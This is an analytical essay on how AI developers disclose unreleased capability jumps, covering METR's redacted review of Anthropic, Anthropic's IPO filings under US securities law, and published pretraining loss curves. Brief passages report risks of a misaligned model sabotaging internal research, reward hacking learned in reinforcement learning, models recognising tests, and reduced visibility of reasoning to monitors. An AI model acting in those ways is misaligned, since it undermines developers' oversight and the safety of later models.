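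By the same reasoning, outsiders could learn little from the June figures. If AI had only doubled researchers' output, the minimum that Kwa inferred from the count of code, overall progress would have been 20% to 30% faster. That is close to the 1.15 to 1.3 times speed-up that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for 2026, according to Mowshowitz. A developer in Anthropic's position could truthfully report a 52-fold, 12-fold, eightfold or twofold gain, depending on what it chose to count, but only the twofold figure is about how fast the models are improving.

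### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

On the same day as the assessment, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by 15 July. METR still agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. Cotra argues from METR's findings that Anthropic has already met the definition of dramatic acceleration. Anthropic itself said in a securities filing that same week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

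Part of the disagreement is about wording. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to 1.8 times the old rate, which would fall short of a twofold threshold that counted only AI's contribution. But Anthropic's first condition concerns overall progress, and its second requires only that AI plausibly explains the acceleration. On that reading, a doubling mostly due to AI is enough.

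The baseline is harder to settle because Anthropic and METR used different ones. Anthropic compares current progress with its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. METR compared it with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, which may include a slow stretch for Anthropic. The same progress would be less than a doubling if measured against a faster earlier period. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times also includes values well below and well above a doubling.

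Because the threshold is so open to interpretation, Anthropic largely decides when it has crossed it, and can defend saying it hasn't for months after others would have said it had. That gives Anthropic some control over when the public gets an official warning, even if it conceals no figures. METR's review limited this control because METR had seen the private figures and could publish its own view.

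METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant and fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training. But Anthropic's researchers described signs that this could soon change, and METR found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of computing power or data, that would keep progress from accelerating further.

### What Anthropic removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement about redactions. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR could also share its highest-level conclusions freely. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

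The right to report redactions makes silence less useful to a developer. In Dye's model, a company can safely stay quiet if outsiders are unsure whether it has anything to disclose. METR's statement removed that uncertainty by telling readers that the evidence existed, roughly what it concerned and which conclusion METR thought it supported. Readers still could not judge whether METR had interpreted the evidence correctly, which matters because METR describes much of it as open to several plausible interpretations.

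The redactions affected some conclusions more than others.

| METR's conclusion | What readers can see of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Progress is about twice as fast | The trend in test scores, without much of the other support |
| AI causes most of the current speed-up | The estimate, without METR's main reasons for it |
| Nothing obvious will stop further acceleration | The conclusion, without the analysis of possible bottlenecks |

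Test scores show how fast Anthropic has been moving. Whether that speed will keep rising depends on how much of the work AI is doing and what bottlenecks could slow progress. Outsiders most need evidence on these two questions to judge whether an intelligence explosion is close, but they can see less of it than of any other kind.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), from two weeks earlier, assessed the danger of Anthropic's models acting against the company's wishes. Anthropic could have redacted any part of that review or vetoed it entirely, but it removed nothing. By contrast, after agreeing in November to let METR report redactions, it removed most of the best evidence.

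METR had seen much less for the October review, which drew only on Anthropic's internal risk report, so there was less to remove. The subject probably mattered too, because a rival could gain much more from learning what makes Anthropic's research faster than from reading how its models might misbehave. This fits the prediction from the economics of disclosure that developers will be least open about the internal process behind their progress.

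### Whether competition justifies the redactions

Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had announced that METR staff were getting access similar to an employee's, and had explained how the company would handle sensitive information. Some information could help people misuse AI, the company wrote, and some was commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Anthropic would therefore show that information to evaluators, who would publish reasoned conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic kept the authority to require redaction of certain sensitive findings.

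Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to Brinsa, he acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details could show other companies how to go faster. That argument is plausible for much of what METR saw. A rival that learned how much computing power Anthropic uses for each area of training, and how much it gains from each, could redirect its own work without repeating Anthropic's experiments. If the redacted passages contain that kind of detail, publishing them would speed up the whole industry just as Amodei was asking it to slow down.

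Outsiders can't test that argument because they can't tell whether a redacted passage was embarrassing or commercially valuable. There is some evidence of good faith. METR published several conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic, including that the company's August report understated the acceleration and that the company may already have crossed its own threshold. A company that used redactions mainly to protect its reputation would have wanted to remove those conclusions. Anthropic may not have been able to, since METR kept control of them, but Anthropic had chosen to work with METR on those terms.

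Rivals may also have learned the most useful fact anyway. Knowing that AI has roughly doubled a leading developer's pace gives every competitor a strong reason to automate more of its own research. Anthropic let METR publish that fact but withheld the details of how it was done. Bhattacharya and Ritter's model predicts this compromise for a company that needs outside money. Chan and Huamani reported that Anthropic was planning to go public later that month, when proof of faster progress could help it sell shares. Its openness about the headline figure is therefore weak evidence of what it would do if it didn't need investors.

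Critics disagree about how much the public lost through the redactions. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer but accepts them as necessary to get the assessment at all. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he had earlier praised the August report for revealing much that the company did not have to disclose, provided it was not leaving out the worst. Brinsa objects more strongly, arguing that if models help build their successors, oversight has to happen between an internal advance and its disclosure, when people outside the company don't have the information to provide it.

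Anthropic said it published its September measurements because the public needs more information while the world considers slowing AI development. The analysis of bottlenecks would be some of the most useful information for that decision, because it bears on how long governments have to act. But it would also help rivals decide where to invest, and Anthropic can't publish it without giving it to them.

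METR's role is meant to get round this problem, but it works only if people trust METR. METR noted that the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". It takes no money from Anthropic, which helps, but it depends on the company for access and could lose it if the relationship soured. EconoTimes cites Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, as saying that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. The published version does not contain enough detail for another team to repeat METR's work.

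Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let lawmakers check METR's conclusions against the full evidence without Anthropic publishing it. Anthropic would then have to trust Congress to keep the material from competitors. Anthropic could also agree to restore the redacted passages after a fixed period, since training methods go out of date, and do so sooner if progress really has doubled in speed.

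## Raising money and the duty to inform investors

Throughout METR's study, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time. A developer that needs money has a reason to reveal an internal capability jump, and a public share sale adds legal duties about what it tells buyers. In November 2026, Anthropic stated in a share-sale document that it had crossed its own acceleration threshold. The pressure to make such statements is strongest during a share sale and much weaker afterwards.

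### Why investors pay for news of unreleased models

Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion in late October, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But it had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Its cash would cover about 15% of that, and the rest has to come from customers or investors.

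Investors are paying mostly for models that don't exist yet or that they can't see. PitchBook (2026), a financial research company, calculated that Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion in May made sense only if revenue reached $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion, so it would have to grow five- to sevenfold. PitchBook noted that no disclosure could confirm such a forecast. Evidence about unreleased models can still make it more believable.

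That belief is worth a lot to the seller, because a higher valuation lets a company raise the same amount by selling a smaller stake. A company that raises $50 billion at a valuation of $1 trillion gives up 5% of its shares, while at $1.25 trillion it gives up 4%. The belief matters more when companies compete for the same investors. In June, New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) quoted analysts who described a race between Anthropic and OpenAI to go public. Investors had valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March. If either company shows that it has a much better model coming, investors will ask the other what it has.

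However, a developer earns this reward by convincing investors, who may be a few dozen funds. It doesn't need to convince the public.

### What private investors hear

A private company can ask potential investors to sign confidentiality agreements, then demonstrate a model and let them question its researchers. The public usually learns how much money the company raised and at what valuation. US companies that raise money this way typically file a short notice called Form D, which lists the amount and the company's executives but does not describe its technology.

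Material written for investors sometimes leaks. In April 2023 TechCrunch obtained a document in which Anthropic told investors it planned to build a model ten times as capable as the best then available. Anthropic also predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch. These were plans rather than test results, but they were bolder than the company's public statements at the time.

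Safe Superintelligence is the extreme case of a company raising money without telling the public what its models can do. Ilya Sutskever, previously OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded it in June 2024 to build superintelligence and sell nothing before then. It raised $1 billion within three months and about $2 billion more by April 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion. The America First Policy Institute noted in 2026 that it had not yet released a model. Nobody outside knows whether investors saw impressive private results or trusted Sutskever's record. Either way, the company's need for money would not force it to announce a capability jump.

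OpenAI is also private, but it sells products and publicises its research. No securities rule required it to announce the Navier–Stokes proof or publish its October mathematics papers. It too has given the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) a confidential draft of the documents for a public share sale, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects that sale next year. Until the sale goes ahead, the public has no right to see the draft.

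A company preparing to go public may meet large institutions privately to gauge their interest before it publishes anything, as long as what it tells them doesn't conflict with its official documents. It must publish its drafts at least 15 days before it starts touring investors to sell the shares. Anthropic gave the SEC its draft on 1 June, and AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) found no public version as of 6 September. Anthropic published on 26 October, nearly five months after it submitted the draft.

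### What Anthropic told buyers of its shares

Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. Buyers are supposed to rely on the main part, the prospectus. Anthropic amended the filing twice in the next 15 days, each time disclosing more about how fast its research was moving.

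*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the October and November versions of a warning from Anthropic. In October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration "until after it has occurred". In an amendment on 2 November, it added that it had missed one in the past. It also said in the amendment that internal estimates and expectations for future models "indicate that we may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress, which is a doubling of pace in which AI plausibly plays a large part. Anthropic also said that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

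Eight days later, Anthropic removed that reassurance and said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", rather than on its current models. A day earlier, it had written in the safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not appear to meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because Anthropic's policy lets it count expected as well as observed progress.

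Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so people who wanted to know whether the company had crossed a major safety threshold had to read a document for share buyers. METR had published its own findings five days before the second amendment, so legal pressure may not have been the only reason for the change. Zinner also points out that Anthropic didn't name the future models, say how much acceleration it expected from them or give a date. According to METR, the material Anthropic redacted included forecasts for future models, so investors got the conclusion without the evidence behind it.

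Anthropic was more specific about achievements that would help sell the shares, as the theory of partial disclosure predicts. *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026) quotes the company's claim that, with Claude, it discovered a molecular machine that might be useful for gene editing.

Anthropic was surprisingly direct about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Mowshowitz reads "closing the loop", as Anthropic calls it, as the core of the business plan, and notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. On that reading, a jump in AI research capability would be excellent news for shareholders. However, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026), Anthropic said in the November amendment that it had no plan to let Claude design and build later models without substantial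 human oversight, even if that became possible. It was considering changes to its policy to keep humans in control.

As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic also kept to its June position that it would not slow down alone. That could somewhat reassure share buyers who worried that the company might give up a lead for safety.

The list of risks Anthropic gave investors runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Anthropic warned that capabilities might advance faster than its safety measures. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes another warning, about internal use: because Claude writes much of the company's code and does a growing share of its research, including safety research, a misaligned model could undermine that work or introduce weaknesses into later models.

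The State of AI, a newsletter, argues that these passages deserve more weight than Anthropic's earlier public warnings because the company can be sued over them. This is only partly right, because companies are rarely sued for mentioning too many dangers, so lawyers tend to add every one they can think of. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thinks Anthropic played down the danger and tried to sound like a normal company. The decision of 10 November is better evidence of what managers believed than any general warning, because it is specific and would not appear in another company's standard text.

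### What US law requires a company to reveal

A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important in deciding whether to buy or sell. The US Supreme Court set out this test in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) and applied it to share trading in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). Under *Basic*, courts weigh how likely an uncertain event is against how much it would matter. If a new model has a one-in-ten chance of raising the value of a $965 billion company by half, the expected gain is about $48 billion, or 5% of the company's value, and most shareholders would want to know about it.

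Companies don't have to publish a fact just because it is material. The Supreme Court also wrote in *Basic* that silence is not misleading unless the company has a duty to speak, and it confirmed in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that shareholders can't use the main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, to sue over silence alone. They can sue over a half-truth, a statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. A developer is therefore usually safe if it says nothing about its unreleased models, but it risks a suit if it says progress is "on trend" while it knows of a jump.

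This freedom has a practical justification. Companies always have unfinished negotiations and early results, many of which come to nothing, and publishing them all immediately would help competitors and confuse shareholders. The United States instead requires reports on a schedule, plus prompt notice of certain events. In the European Union, by contrast, listed companies must publish price-sensitive information as soon as possible unless they have good grounds for delay.

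American disclosure rules are strictest for an IPO. If the registration statement is misleading about a material fact on the day it takes effect, or omits one it had to contain, people who bought the shares can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. Congress shields many forecasts by listed companies from lawsuits, but that protection does not cover IPOs. The SEC does not check the prospectus for investors, and the cover of Anthropic's prospectus states that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document.

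| Stage | Who gets the information | What the company owes them |
|---|---|---|
| Private fundraising | The investors it approaches | No lies or misleading half-truths |
| Public offering | Anyone who reads the prospectus | Every material fact the rules call for, correct when the shares go on sale |
| After listing | Anyone who reads its reports | Scheduled reports and prompt notice of certain events |

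The law also discourages companies from presenting something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, for repeating a warning about possible security failures without mentioning one it had already found. Alphabet later paid $350 million to settle. Anthropic first warned that it might miss an acceleration, then admitted that it had missed one. A lawyer who knew the Alphabet case would advise that change, but Anthropic has not explained it.

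While an offering is under way, companies must also avoid promoting the shares outside the prospectus, so that they don't build up excitement before buyers have the full facts. Anthropic announced its June draft in two short paragraphs that cited the rule permitting such notices, and its October announcement contained little more. In 2004 Google had to add a *Playboy* interview with its founders to its prospectus because the magazine published it during the offering.

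These limits could give a developer a reason to hold back news of a jump, but they don't stop it from talking about its ordinary business. Three days after the June notice, Anthropic published figures on how AI was speeding up its work. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added, and remarked that Anthropic was urging an industrywide pause while preparing to go public. Three months after PitchBook reported that OpenAI had filed its own draft, OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes proof. If the publicity rules restrained either company, they had little effect on its claims about capability.

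### A jump found the week after a quarterly report

Suppose a listed developer files its quarterly report on 1 May. On 8 May its staff discover that an unreleased model has doubled the pace of their research. The news is probably material, but the report was correct when the company filed it, and courts disagree about whether a company ever has to update a statement that later events make outdated. A listed company must report certain events within four business days, such as the departure of its chief executive or a serious cyberattack, but a better model is not one of those events.

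The developer can therefore usually stay silent until its next quarterly report in early August. By then, at double speed, it will have made as much progress as it used to make in six months. In the report, it has to describe known trends that are likely to affect its finances and update its list of risks, but it doesn't have to publish test scores, and a sentence like Anthropic's "may imminently meet" might be enough.

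Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, comes closer to requiring immediate disclosure, since listed companies must publish material news promptly. But a company may wait if it can keep the news confidential and early publication would harm its business. Most internal capability jumps meet both conditions. Courts have generally not let shareholders sue over breaches of exchange rules.

Silence becomes harder in a few situations:

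- The developer wants to sell more shares. It then has to tell buyers about the jump or postpone the sale.
- Executives who know about the jump want to trade. They must wait until the public knows too.
- Someone asks about progress. Executives can decline to answer, but can't give a misleading reply.
- The developer wants to brief a favoured shareholder. It must tell everyone at the same time, unless the shareholder agrees to keep the information confidential.

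The last restriction matters most for private briefings. A listed company can no longer win over individual investors with secret demonstrations and leave them free to trade. It can still brief government officials and outside evaluators, because the rule covers people likely to trade on what they hear.

Anthropic could stay silent about a jump for longer than in the example. Its prospectus already covered the third quarter, so its next regular report is the annual one. A newly listed company in the size category Anthropic selected on its Form S-1 normally has until the end of March to file that report. A jump in late November 2026 could therefore stay out of its regular reports for four months. But Anthropic has $895 billion of commitments, so it will probably want to raise money again, and would then have to update investors sooner.

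Shareholders have few other ways to get the information. Anthropic's founders control 50.1% of the vote on most matters, so new shareholders can't outvote them. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against the company's stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. That duty would equally help them defend publishing something that hurt the share price or keeping a dangerous advance quiet.

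### The listing and the Riemann proof

Alpöge says the Riemann proof was finished on 16 November 2026. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and the proof was released the next day. These dates don't show why the announcement came when it did. A proof that long takes time to prepare for release, and lawyers have reasons to be cautious about publicity during an offering, but neither fact is evidence of what anyone at Anthropic intended.

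The order of events does show a gap in the law. People who bought shares at the offering price without knowing about the proof were not hurt, because the news they missed was good. IPO law compensates buyers whose shares turn out to be worth less than they paid, so a company that hides an unexpectedly strong model has little reason to fear lawsuits from them. Hidden good news hurts people who sell for too little, such as the shareholders who sued in *Basic v. Levinson* after selling their shares while the company was denying that it was in merger talks. In an IPO, the sellers are the company and some of its existing shareholders, and at least the company knows how strong its model is.

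An internal capability jump may still be bad news for buyers, because it could lead to export controls like those of June or force the company to spend more on safety. If Anthropic had known in November that a new model was likely to trigger such controls, and had left this out of the prospectus, buyers would have had a much stronger legal case. Securities law therefore does more to make companies disclose the dangers of a jump than its size.

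### Punishing exaggeration

Fundraising also tempts developers to claim advances they haven't made. The SEC and federal prosecutors have brought several cases against companies that exaggerated their use of AI. In March 2024 the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions agreed to pay a total of $400,000 over false claims about the AI they used. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation, a listed company, had misled investors about its drive-through ordering system, which needed human help with most orders.

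Fraud law also applies to what private companies tell investors. In April 2025, prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud for raising more than $40 million on the claim that AI completed customers' purchases. They alleged that workers in the Philippines and elsewhere completed the purchases by hand, and that the app's automation rate was effectively zero.

Claims like these are easier to disprove than a claim about an unreleased frontier model. Investigators could count the purchases that Nate's workers completed, but they would struggle to disprove OpenAI's claim about its research intern. Courts tend to treat words such as "breakthrough" as sales talk that no reasonable investor relies on. A developer therefore takes a larger legal risk by publishing an exact speed-up than by boasting vaguely, although the exact figure is far more useful to the public.

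## OpenAI and Anthropic publish their pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026, three days after Anthropic's shares began trading, OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its models since GPT-3.5, though no securities rule required it to. The lowest loss belonged to a model it had not released. On 4 December Anthropic responded with its own loss curve, which ended with three unreleased models. Outsiders could now estimate how far each company's internal models were ahead of its products.

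Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text. At each point in a document, the model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that followed. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Its perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, would be 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Developers measure the loss on text the model did not see in training, so the model can't score well by memorising.

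### What the two curves show

OpenAI measures its models' loss on a fixed sample of its own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, according to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026). *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that the loss then barely changed for almost three years, up to GPT-5.2. It fell steeply in 2026, to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model.

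In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the released models' losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The unreleased model is a little over two months ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra at the new pace, an improvement that would have taken about 16 months at the old one.

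OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. If the new pace holds, it will reach that range in February or March 2027. Yudkowsky objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, so the curve may help predict when new abilities will appear but not which ones.

The pace may not continue. *gw's Shortform* (2026), by the LessWrong user gw, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem, so the gains from two years of ordinary human research appeared at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March in similar terms. If gw is right, the steep drop shows OpenAI catching up and is little evidence that AI is speeding up its research. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, though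 OpenAI admits that its test uses only a small amount of text.

Anthropic's curve also bends in 2026, but less sharply. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives losses of 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023, 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026. By November the best unreleased model had reached 0.225. On these figures, Anthropic's loss fell in 2026 at about twice its rate between Claude 1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or slightly more. This rough calculation uses only a few points, but it is close to METR's estimate that Anthropic's overall progress had doubled.

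Much of the change is visible only in the unreleased models. The loss fell by 0.013 between Mythos Preview in April and Fable 5.2, the best model on sale in November. The unreleased models' loss fell by the same amount between August and November. Anthropic also published the unreleased models' scores on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Anthropic model | Loss | Index |
|---|---|---|
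| Fable 5.1, released in August | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5, released in September | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2, the best on sale in November | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Unreleased, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The November model is the strongest that Anthropic uses internally. It leads Fable 5.2 by 6.9 points, or about two months of progress at the unreleased models' recent pace. That gap matches the America First Policy Institute's estimate for the whole industry in early 2026, but anyone can check the calculation using Anthropic's figures.

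### Why the levels cannot be compared

OpenAI and Anthropic each test their models on their own code, and some code is much more repetitive than other code and so easier to predict. Anthropic's 0.225 could therefore be much lower than OpenAI's 0.732 even if Anthropic were not ahead.

The companies may also divide text into tokens differently. If one company's tokens are twice as long, the same file contains half as many of them, and each is about twice as hard to predict, so the average loss per token doubles even if the models are equally good. This can distort a single company's curve too. OpenAI divided text differently for GPT-4o than for GPT-4, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the published figures don't correct for this.

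Outsiders can compare only the slopes of the loss curves, according to *Anthropic の研究* (2026) on the Japanese site oaoage. Longer tokens would also make the slopes steeper, so it is safest to compare each company's recent pace with its own past pace.

Testing both companies' models on the same text would make their losses easier to compare, especially if the testers measured loss per character rather than per token. But a model trained mostly on code will predict code better than an equally capable model trained mostly on books. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compared models trained on different collections of text, so it used ordinary tests of ability instead of loss.

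### How a jump could leave the loss unchanged

After pretraining, a model goes through reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and gets a reward for doing them well. Developers measure the loss before this stage, so it doesn't reflect anything the model learns there. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), calls loss an excellent research tool but gives this omission as one of three reasons not to base a limit on it alone.

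| Model | Loss on its developer's own test | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The three Claude models have almost the same loss but differ by ten points in ability. GPT-4o and o1 differ by even more. If OpenAI had published its loss every month while o1 was internal, it could have truthfully reported no improvement from o1.

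Anthropic's unreleased models show the same problem on a smaller scale. The August model's loss was 0.010 below Fable 5.1's, and the November model's was 0.012 below Fable 5.2's, so an outsider who saw only those figures would have thought the gap was steady. On the index, the gap grew from 1.2 points to 6.9. Part of that growth may be noise, since these are single scores for a few models.

OpenAI disclosed less about its own unreleased model. According to 机器之心, Anthropic had no index score for OpenAI's model. Outsiders therefore know how well the model predicts code after pretraining, but not what reinforcement learning has added or will add.

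The amount of computation used to train a model is no better a public sign of a jump. On the day of Kaplan's article, Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding that amount in a single training run. Someone watching for enormous training runs could miss an internal capability jump, and would depend even more on what the developer chose to disclose.

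### Common limits and the employees' letter

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that publishing the company's pretraining loss gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but that the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. He wanted the leading developers to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models' behaviour well enough. A developer can't easily ask others to accept a limit on a quantity it keeps secret, so OpenAI published its own figures first.

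Loss is useful for this purpose because it sums up broad ability in one number, and models don't reach its limit as quickly as they do on ordinary tests. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, which gives them time to prepare. In August, Anthropic's unreleased model already had almost the same loss as the later Fable 5.2, although its index score was 3.6 points lower.

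The idea of slowing down together had been spreading inside the companies for months. In July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter which eventually drew 1,171 signatures. It describes a real risk that AI research done by AI will advance faster than people's ability to control the results, and says that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing all frontier AI development.

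Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, stresses that the letter asked for the option to pause later, not for anyone to pause now. Pachocki, Kaplan and Dario Amodei signed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed it. In a comment beside the letter, John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted developers to start designing tools for pacing AI voluntarily, before the government got involved. The two loss curves are a step toward such tools.

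When Amodei called for a slower pace in September, he did not specify how to measure it. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, presents Pachocki's proposal as an answer. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a broader version in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, with limits on how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that these limits could loosen as confidence in safety methods grows.

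Anthropic published its figures because OpenAI had. Kaplan praised Pachocki for sharing data that developers rarely reveal, and wrote, "I'm responding in kind". Anthropic also faced some outside pressure. Daniel Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI for having shared more than Anthropic, and Ajeya Cotra of METR hoped that other companies would follow. Mowshowitz publicly called on Anthropic to publish four days before it did. Unravelling starts this way, because once OpenAI had disclosed its curve, people could reasonably ask what Anthropic's silence meant.

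Both companies also had good news to share. OpenAI has tracked perplexity since at least 2019, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race, Proposes Shared Progress Metric* (2026). OpenAI didn't publish the curve while it was nearly flat, but did once the curve had turned sharply downward and the company was preparing to sell shares. Anthropic told its new shareholders that it had a model well ahead of anything on sale. The safety reasons may still have been sincere, since fast progress also makes limits seem urgent. But neither company has yet shown that it would publish a curve that made it look weak.

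### Whether the exchange can last

So far, developers have little reason to falsify their loss, because nothing depends on the exact number. If a common limit took effect, a developer close to it would gain by making its models look worse than they are. According to Kaplan, the developer could change the last part of pretraining, use a different training objective or let the format of the test text drift away from what the model had learned. None of these changes has to make the finished model worse, and customers don't pay for low loss. To make a model look worse on a broad index, a developer would have to sell a weaker product or lie about the results, which an auditor could detect more easily.

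A developer could also obey the limit and put more effort into reinforcement learning. By the figures for OpenAI's models, a limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Kaplan thinks this shift could be dangerous, because flaws in the tasks used for reinforcement learning can teach a model to chase rewards in ways nobody intended. In Anthropic's automated tests, its latest models with stronger pretraining behaved somewhat better than those with weaker pretraining. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, partly because the best-behaved model was also the best at recognising when it was being tested.

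OpenAI has the opposite worry. As loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor that reasoning see less. Kaplan accepts this but expects the models that do the monitoring to improve as well. Loss does not measure how much of the work of building new models AI does, or whether people are getting better at monitoring it, both of which Lorica (2026) wants to know in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

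Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add an index of finished models' abilities, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up research. Someone needs to check all of these, but outsiders can't rerun either company's loss test because the models and code are private. Both companies have promised to let independent evaluators work inside them with access similar to an employee's, where they could test unreleased models directly. METR has already checked Anthropic's progress this way, although Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence.

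Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei wants the law to require such evaluators and to limit how fast AI systems improve themselves. Amodei also said that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Rivals can't confirm a delay like this from a loss curve, because a missing point could mean that Anthropic trained nothing or that it trained a model and left it out.

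The exchange is easiest to keep up while publishing gives rivals little advantage. They can't tell from a loss figure who is ahead or how a developer achieved it. If a developer made a much larger jump, publishing its next point would help rivals far more, and it could delay the point or stop publishing when the public most needed the information. A fixed schedule covering every model above a certain size would make a missing point easy to notice.

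It also covers only two companies. After Kaplan's article, people called on Google to publish its curve too. Senior staff at Google and Meta had signed the July letter, but their signatures don't commit their employers to publish anything. Pachocki says developers want to slow down, but fears that if one company did so alone, another that didn't would gain control of the technology. If OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down while a rival that published nothing caught up, they would have a strong reason to abandon the limits. Publishing figures without agreeing on limits could also be dangerous, because in some models of an AI race, developers take more risks when they learn that they are nearly level.

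Recruiting might lead other developers to publish theirs too. Amodei says he asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the approach but suspects that some candidates give whatever reason they think Anthropic wants to hear. If researchers began to choose employers partly by what they disclosed, a developer that disclosed nothing would find it harder to hire them, even if it didn't need investors.

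## Leaks, staff warnings and incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic chose to publish their loss curves. Two days after OpenAI's curve appeared, the public also heard about both companies' unreleased models from unnamed insiders. Such leaks, and accidents that expose what a model can do, limit how long a developer can conceal an internal capability jump.

### What insiders told Axios

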